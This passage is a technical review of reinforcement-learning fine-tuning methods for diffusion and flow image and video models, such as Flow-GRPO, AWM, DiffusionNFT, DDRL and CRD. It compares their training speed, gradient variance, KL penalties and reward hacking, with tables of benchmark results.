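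For a given xₜ, the two targets have the same average, so with unlimited data they would produce the same network. But individual targets scatter more widely when they come from xₛ. The extra variance in each entry is

κ = (1 − t)²·s² / (t²·[t²·(1 − s)² − s²·(1 − t)²])

which is zero for a clean output (s = 0) and grows without limit as s approaches t.

Suppose the outputs are single numbers drawn from N(0, 1) and t = 0.5. Given xₜ, the ordinary velocity target has a variance of 2. With ten evenly spaced sampling steps, the next noise level is 0.4, and κ adds 3.2 to that variance. With 40 steps, the next level is 0.475, and κ adds 18. Each step has its own noise, so training on every step of the longer path averages out most of this increase, but it takes four times as many network runs.

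To test the effect without rewards, Xue and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and 64-by-64 ImageNet with both clean and noisy targets. Models trained with the noisy target still learned the right thing but took much longer to reach a given image quality. On CIFAR-10, at a noise level equivalent to t = 0.83, the target variance was 126 with clean images and about 96,000 with noisy ones.

The theorem about DDPO assumes a single step, an average over unlimited data, and no error from finite step sizes. It also assumes that neighbouring points on the sampler's path have the same joint distribution as neighbouring points in the noising process. Even with a perfect network, this is true only if σ² = 2t/(1 − t). Flow-GRPO's usual setting gives 0.49·t/(1 − t), about a quarter of that, and guidance adds to the mismatch. The variance formula also leaves out the advantages, which add randomness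 to both kinds of training. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect slower learning from sampling steps, but it can't be used to predict how much slower.

### Speed and final scores

The next table shows Xue and colleagues' results comparing AWM with Flow-GRPO. The last column comes from an earlier set-up, in which AWM used the same type of noisy sampler and the same guidance strength (4.5) as Flow-GRPO.

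| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speed-up | Speed-up in the early set-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.95 | 0.95, later 0.985 | 16.5 | 8.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, OCR | 0.89 in 416 GPU hours | 0.92 in 22 | 19.1 | 23.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 in 956 GPU hours | 23.11 in 28 | 34.7 | 10.5 |
| FLUX, OCR | 0.95 in 344 GPU hours | 0.95 in 40 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
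| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 in 339 GPU hours | 23.08 in 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The early set-up is the fairer test of the loss itself, because the later one also dropped guidance, used a better sampler with fewer steps, gave high noise more weight and changed the reference model. AWM was still about eight times as fast on GenEval in the early set-up. The later changes doubled that speed-up and more than tripled the PickScore speed-up. The early OCR figure is for reaching 0.89, an easier target than 0.92. Even in the early set-up, AWM trained on only four noise levels per image, so some of its advantage may come from updates that take less compute and not from a less noisy target.

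The largest speed-up, 34.7 times, is for reaching a PickScore that took Flow-GRPO 956 GPU hours. AWM reached its own best score, 24.03, in 992 GPU hours, so with about the same computation it scored roughly one point higher than Flow-GRPO, a substantial difference on the PickScore scale.

Zheng and colleagues report similar results for DiffusionNFT. It reached a GenEval score of 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 and needed guidance. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast in elapsed time. Zheng and colleagues also trained a single model on five rewards in 1,700 iterations. It scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on OCR, close to the scores of Flow-GRPO models trained separately on each. Those models did much worse outside their own task. The one trained on GenEval, for example, scored 0.66 on OCR.

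*GenEval* scoring is wrong often enough that 0.98 is not clearly better than 0.95, so the main argument for loss-based training is that it is faster. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also concludes from earlier experiments that methods that re-noise finished images train significantly faster.

### Separating the objective, the estimate and the sampler

Flow-GRPO and its competitors differ in many ways. In February 2026, Choi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the only reward and varied three of these: the training objective, the method of estimating probability, and the sampler. The "plain" objective in the table multiplies the probability ratio by the advantage, without clipping. The "proximal" one adds a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, and the "regression" one fits the log-ratio to the advantage.

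| Objective | Probability from | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | sampling steps | noisy | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.83 |
| Plain | sampling steps | noisy, with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 1.15 |
| Plain | denoising loss | noisy | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.75 |
| Plain | denoising loss | deterministic | 0.96 | 22.77 | 1.19 |
| Proximal | denoising loss | noisy | 0.96 | 23.25 | 1.35 |
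| Proximal | denoising loss | deterministic | 0.96 | 22.85 | 1.26 |
| Regression | denoising loss | noisy | 0.94 | 22.79 | 1.16 |
| Regression | denoising loss | deterministic | 0.96 | 22.97 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | denoising loss | deterministic | 0.94 | 22.45 | 1.03 |

The final scores don't support Choi and colleagues' conclusion that the probability estimate matters most and the objective has little effect. With the plain objective, a noisy sampler and no guidance, training on sampling steps scored slightly higher on GenEval than training on the denoising loss. Switching the loss-based run to the proximal objective made a bigger difference, raising GenEval from 0.90 to 0.96 and PickScore by more than a point. The plain loss-based run was the only one that needed gradient clipping to remain stable, so its low score may reflect unstable training. The objective mattered little only when the sampler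 was deterministic. No run combined sampling steps with the proximal or regression objective, so it is unknown whether either objective would have improved training on sampling steps as much.

The evidence about speed is stronger. Loss-based training reached a GenEval score of 0.95 after far fewer prompts than Flow-GRPO, whichever sampler it used. Measured in GPU hours, it was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO when it used the noisy sampler, but 4.68 times as fast when it used the deterministic one. Most of that difference arose because the noisy sampler needed about 40 steps to produce clean images, while the deterministic one needed 10. The choice of sampler therefore saved more computation than the choice of estimate. But only loss-based training can use the deterministic sampler, because training on sampling steps requires the probability of each step, and a deterministic step has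 no probability to calculate.

Guidance helps explain why one run based on sampling steps came within 0.01 of the best loss-based runs on GenEval. It raised that run's score from 0.92 to 0.95, but doubled the computation for each sampling step. Choi and colleagues also tested every model on GenEval with a guidance strength of 4.5. This may have favoured the model that had trained with guidance, since the others had learned to produce good images without it.

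### Why one method has two very different scores

In the same paper, Choi and colleagues list AWM at 0.89 on GenEval, well below the 0.985 that Xue and colleagues report. Training length is one likely cause, since Choi and colleagues trained AWM for 200 updates and their own best method for 720.

The settings may also have differed. Choi and colleagues say they used the published hyperparameters but turned guidance off. AWM's main set-up also has no guidance, but its early set-up was tuned with guidance, and settings that work for guided images may not suit unguided ones. Choi and colleagues also describe AWM as using a constant timestep weighting and one noise draw, whereas Xue and colleagues' main experiments used a weight of t and six draws. In Xue and colleagues' tests, four draws gave a lower final GenEval score than six.

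The deterministic sampler is a less likely cause. Xue and colleagues found that AWM reached similar rewards with deterministic and noisy sampling, although they tested this on OCR and ImageReward, not on GenEval.

Training length can't fully explain AWM's lower scores, because AWM also scored only 0.80 on OCR after 100 updates, whereas DiffusionNFT scored 0.93 after 70. The lower scores are therefore poor evidence of what AWM can achieve, but they suggest that it is sensitive to its settings.

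### One policy gradient behind both methods

*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) derives both kinds of training from the same policy gradient. Let V(xₜ) be the average advantage of the finished outputs that could come from xₜ. Training should change the model's predictions so that the sampler moves in a direction that increases V, which requires an estimate of the gradient ∇V.

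Flow-GRPO estimates ∇V by multiplying the advantage by the random noise from a sampling step. If the sampler exactly reverses the noising process, the same gradient equals

∇V = −((1 − t)/t)·E[A·(u − v_old) | xₜ]

where A is the advantage, u the velocity target, and v_old the prediction of the model that generated the image. AWM and DiffusionNFT estimate this average from one image at a time. Their estimate has the same mean as Flow-GRPO's but less variance, because it averages out the random noise of individual steps.

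Xu and colleagues conclude that the difference in performance comes from variance, not from a different principle of learning. They report that their variance reduction closed the efficiency gap between Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT in experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image. They also propose estimating ∇V from the whole group of images for a prompt, which lowers the variance further without generating more images.

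This agrees with Xue and colleagues' explanation and makes Choi and colleagues' conclusion about the estimate more plausible. But the derivation assumes small updates and a sampler that adds noise. The fastest loss-based runs use deterministic samplers, for which the two kinds of training are not equivalent.

### What sampling steps still do better

Training on sampling steps has an advantage when the model being trained differs from the one that generated the images. In that case, subtracting a baseline b from every reward for a prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next steps always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the baseline adds nothing to the average gradient.

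The denoising loss lacks this property, as *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) points out. Subtracting b adds −b·‖v − u‖² to the loss. On average, the gradient of this term with respect to v is

−2b·(v − v_q)

where v_q is the average target for images from the sampling model. The term vanishes only while v equals v_q. Suppose v_q = 0 and training has already moved v to 0.2. A baseline of 0.5 then gives a gradient of −0.2, so the next update pushes v further from 0, whatever the rewards were. With a positive baseline, this bias always reinforces the movement that has already happened.

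Taking one update per batch largely avoids the problem, and a penalty for moving away from the sampling model counteracts it. But even the first update can be somewhat biased, because a real network's predictions differ slightly from the average targets of its own images.

*DiffusionART* points out another advantage of Flow-GRPO, which is that it trains the network on the noisy images the sampler passes through. Loss-based training instead adds new noise to the finished images, and the results may differ from what the network encounters during sampling. Zheng and colleagues, however, object that a model trained only on its sampling steps may stop being a consistent denoiser, so that its intermediate images no longer match noised versions of its outputs.

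Flow-GRPO can also learn from the low-quality images that Liu and colleagues generate in ten noisy steps, because training only has to make good paths more likely. Loss-based methods use the finished image as a training target, so the model can learn the image's flaws. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, deterministic samplers worked better than noisy ones for generating these targets, especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise.

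Newer versions of training on sampling steps have closed part of the gap. TempFlow-GRPO concentrates the randomness at chosen points along the sampling path, so that differences in reward show which steps mattered. In Xue and colleagues' comparison, it scored 0.97 on GenEval and was 2.8 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, but AWM was still about six times faster than TempFlow-GRPO.

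## Can the denoising loss limit reward hacking?

Training on the denoising loss raises rewards quickly, but the images can get worse as the reward rises. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* reports that in text-rendering tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT raised OCR accuracy from 0.59 to 0.97, while ImageReward, a preference score not used in training, fell from 0.87 to −0.81. A denoising error can also be used to keep the model close to its starting point or to real data. This reduces the damage, but it can't correct a reward that favours the worse of two ordinary images.

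### How models game a reward

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) measured the loss of variety in FLUX.1-Dev when the preference model HPS-v2.1 was the reward. The test used 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, styles, layouts and tones. DanceGRPO, like Flow-GRPO, trains on sampling steps.

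| Measure (higher is better) | Before training | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPS-v2.1, the reward | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| Range of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Variation in layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Variation in tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

PickScore barely changed. It scores each image separately, so it can't detect that a model keeps producing the same picture. Adding a CLIP score as a second reward reduced the damage. Flow-GRPO then kept a GenEval score of 0.636, but its measured range of styles still fell to 0.133.

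The kind of damage depends on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro-1B, an image generator that does not use diffusion, with different rewards. Training with an earlier HPS model led to oversaturated colours, and training with an object detector led to plain scenes built around the requested objects. Malformed objects, such as duplicated limbs, appeared with every reward they tried.

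Reward hacking also occurs in video models. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2025) trained NVIDIA's video model Cosmos2.5 on VideoAlign, a learned score for visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. After 256 iterations of DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO, voters preferred the trained model's videos in 4% to 8% of comparisons and the original model's in 32% to 84%, depending on the run. The rest were ties.

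### The KL penalty as a difference between predictions

The usual remedy is the penalty β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). When the sampler adds noise, the two models draw each step from normal distributions with the same variance, σ²h, so the KL divergence for one step is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ²h. In Flow-GRPO's sampler the means differ only through the predicted velocities, which gives

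(h/(2σ²))·[1 + σ²·(1 − t)/(2t)]²·‖v(xₜ) − v_ref(xₜ)‖²

If we sum this over the steps and average over the policy's sampling paths, we get the divergence between the two models' path distributions. When σ² = 2t/(1 − t), the sampler reverses the noising process and the factor in front reduces to h·(1 − t)/t, which is the ELBO's weighting again.

Loss-based methods compute the same squared difference on re-noised copies of the policy's finished outputs, usually with a simpler weighting. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this penalty can punish a change in how the sampler reaches its images even if the images stay the same.

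### What a penalty on the model's own outputs can miss

Both versions measure the difference between the policy and the reference model on images that the policy generated. Ye and colleagues blame reward hacking on this choice. The reference model learned to denoise real images, so its predictions are unreliable on strange ones, and an image can be implausible even when the two models differ little on it. They tested the idea with β = 0.1, ten times their usual value. The divergence levelled off midway through training, but later videos still developed noisy textures.

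In principle, a small path divergence guarantees that the policy's outputs aren't extremely rare under the reference model. But the reference model is an imperfect copy of the data, and some of its outputs are flawed. Suppose a policy produces only the 1% of the reference model's outputs with the highest reward. The divergence is then log 100, or about 4.6, so the penalty at β = 0.01 is only 0.046 units of reward. That 1% could consist of glitches or nearly identical images.

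Averaging over data instead of the policy's outputs gives the divergence in the other direction, KL(p_data ‖ π). Suppose half of the real images for a prompt are type A and half are type B, and the reference model matches them exactly.

| Policy's share of type A | KL averaged over the policy's outputs | KL averaged over data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
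| 100% | 0.69 | infinite |

The first direction gives only a small penalty for losing type B entirely, while the second gives an infinite one. But the second direction only weakly penalizes outputs that never occur in the data. If they make up 10% of the policy's outputs, the penalty is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, however bad they are.

### Adding the denoising loss on data

Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), the method that Ye and colleagues propose, uses the second direction. The divergence KL(p_data ‖ π) equals a constant minus the average log-probability that the policy gives to the data. Replacing log-probability with the ELBO turns this into the ordinary denoising loss on the data. (For whole paths, with the ELBO's weights, the match is exact.) Write u for the velocity target and v_data for the ideal prediction, the average of u given xₜ. Then

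E‖v − u‖² = E‖v − v_data‖² + E‖v_data − u‖²

The last term does not depend on the policy, so the loss on data is, up to a constant, also a squared difference between two predictions, but evaluated on noised data rather than on the policy's own images.

In each iteration, DDRL raises the probability of the sampling steps that produced videos with above-average rewards and lowers the denoising loss on videos from a dataset. The training code doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory. Developers who lack a suitable dataset can generate one with the original model before training.

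Ye and colleagues prove that the best policy is proportional to p_data·exp(R/β), but the proof replaces the reward with −exp(−(R − Z)/β), where Z is a kind of average reward. Their algorithm omits this transformation. Without it, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(x) = p_data(x)/(μ − R(x)/β)

where μ makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy still favours higher rewards, but less sharply. If type A has a reward of 1, type B has a reward of 0 and β = 0.1, type B keeps a share of 4.8%, compared with 0.005% under the theorem's formula. The simplification may therefore help to preserve variety.

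The experiments used versions of Cosmos2.5 with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters and took about a million GPU hours. Fifteen people compared about 9,600 pairs of videos without knowing which method had made each video. The table shows text-to-video results for the smaller model with VideoAlign as the reward. The last column is the percentage of comparisons that DDRL won minus the percentage it lost.

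| Method | Reward | Agreement with the prompt | DDRL's lead in votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.408 | 1.69 | 22.9 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 1.50 | 10.5 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 1.76 | – |

DanceGRPO got the highest reward by improving visual quality and motion, but it followed the prompt less closely. DDRL improved all three parts of the score. It also led the vote in all 24 comparisons across models, rewards and tasks, by 3.1 to 22.9 points. With roughly 400 votes per comparison, the smallest leads could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all 24.

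However, half of the voters had co-written the paper and may have recognised their method's style. The main comparison also stopped after 128 iterations to avoid the rival methods' worst reward hacking. At that point, DDRL beat the original model by more than it beat DanceGRPO, so DanceGRPO may not yet have made the model worse overall.

DDRL also worked with synthetic data. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised OCR accuracy from 0.566 to 0.823, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.845. But DDRL led Flow-GRPO by 22.1 points in the vote, and its ImageReward score stayed at 1.14, while Flow-GRPO's was 1.03. The synthetic images often contained misspelled text, but their detailed backgrounds made the model less likely to fill the picture with one large caption.

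Ye and colleagues suggest that a rise in the loss on data could also warn of reward hacking. They observed that when this loss rose by more than 10%, the model's outputs were mostly hacked, but they did not test the warning sign systematically.

*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restraint to loss-based training of video models by adding the ordinary denoising loss on real videos to the advantage-weighted loss on generated ones. It also keeps retraining the reward model to distinguish real videos from generated ones, so a trick that once earned a high reward can stop working.

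### Matching rewards within a prompt

Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) limits how far the reward can push in the first place. For the optimal policy, the reward R and the implicit reward R̂ = β·log(π\*/π_ref) differ only by β·log Z(c), which is the same for every image generated from one prompt. Subtracting the group's average from both removes it:

Rᵢ − average R = R̂ᵢ − average R̂

CRD estimates the current policy's implicit reward, R̂, from the difference between the reference model's denoising loss and the policy's. It then minimises the squared difference between the centred implicit rewards and the centred rewards. For example, if two images have rewards of 1 and 0, the centred rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. Implicit rewards of 0.3 and 0.1 give only +0.1 and −0.1 when centred, so training moves them further apart. Training stops doing this once the implicit rewards differ by 1, whereas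 an advantage-weighted loss would continue.

Centring leaves one freedom, though. Implicit rewards of −4 and −5 fit just as well as 0.5 and −0.5, so the denoising loss on every image in the group can rise without affecting the fit. The reference model in R̂ also follows the policy during training, so the reward's influence can accumulate over many updates. CRD therefore needs separate controls on drift:

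- The reference model in R̂ changes slowly, while a separate, faster-changing copy generates the images. When the reference changed quickly, rewards rose sooner, but the model ended up producing plain text on flat backgrounds.
- A squared prediction difference pulls the policy toward the original model's guided prediction. The policy samples without guidance, and the original model is much weaker that way, so a pull toward its unguided prediction would lower image quality.
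- The code multiplies this pull by the image's raw reward, between 0 and 1. Poor images can change freely, and the pull is strongest on images that already score well, where further gains are more likely to come from exploiting the scorer.

CRD reached an OCR accuracy of 0.92 with ImageReward unchanged at 0.87. DiffusionNFT's ImageReward was much worse, at −0.81, but its OCR accuracy was five points higher, and hacking tends to worsen as the reward rises. Guidance alone may provide much of the protection against hacking. Advantage Weighted Matching had an ImageReward of −0.64 when trained without guidance and 0.96 with it, at an OCR accuracy of 0.96. With guidance, it beat CRD on both measures, although the paper describes its images as oversaturated. On GenEval, CRD scored 0.93 and raised ImageReward to 0.98.

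### How much variety survives at the same reward

Passaro and colleagues compared models when each first reached a GenEval score of about 0.95, so that their rewards were roughly equal. They generated 64 images per prompt and measured the average perceptual distance between them. RAM, the loss-based method they build on, penalizes the squared difference between the trained model's predictions and the original model's, with strength β.

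| Model | Variety |
| --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before training | 0.302 |
| Advantage Weighted Matching | 0.095 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.109 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 0.163 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 0.170 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 0.184 |
| RAM, β = 2, with a bonus for variety | 0.200 |

A stronger penalty preserved more variety, but only up to a point, since RAM with β = 4 never reached 0.95. The bonus in the last row increases with an image's distance from the others in its group and decreases with its distance from eight samples of the original model. It acts directly on the outputs and also reduced drift from the original model.

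Even with the bonus, the model lost a third of its variety. Some loss is unavoidable because many of the original images get the prompt wrong, and removing them reduces variety. The figures for the first three trained models come from single checkpoints, so small differences among them mean little. Passaro and colleagues also note that staying close to the original model preserves its biases along with its variety.

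### Errors close to the data

No restraint of this kind helps when the reward misjudges ordinary images. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) points out that if the reference model finds two images equally likely, their relative probability after training depends only on the reward. If the worse image's reward is 0.1 higher and β = 0.1, the trained model produces it 2.7 times as often as the better one. Replacing π_ref with the data distribution, as DDRL's theorem does, does not fix this, and CRD fits a mistaken reward difference as closely as a correct one. A larger β reduces the effect of mistaken and correct differences equally.

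Such errors are common. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images in which one image had visible defects and the other did not. Eight existing rewards scored the clean image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, and HPS did so in 53%, with ties counted as half. Real photographs rarely show duplicated limbs, so DDRL with real data may discourage that defect. Synthetic data from a model that makes the same mistakes would offer less protection.

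GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, is designed to find the untrustworthy rewards. It compares an image's rank under the training reward with its average rank under two other scorers, and applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose first rank most exceeds the second. This can work only where the other scorers don't share the training reward's error. The two scorers are ImageReward and an aesthetic score, which rated the clean image higher in 68% and 42% of Hong and colleagues' pairs, respectively.
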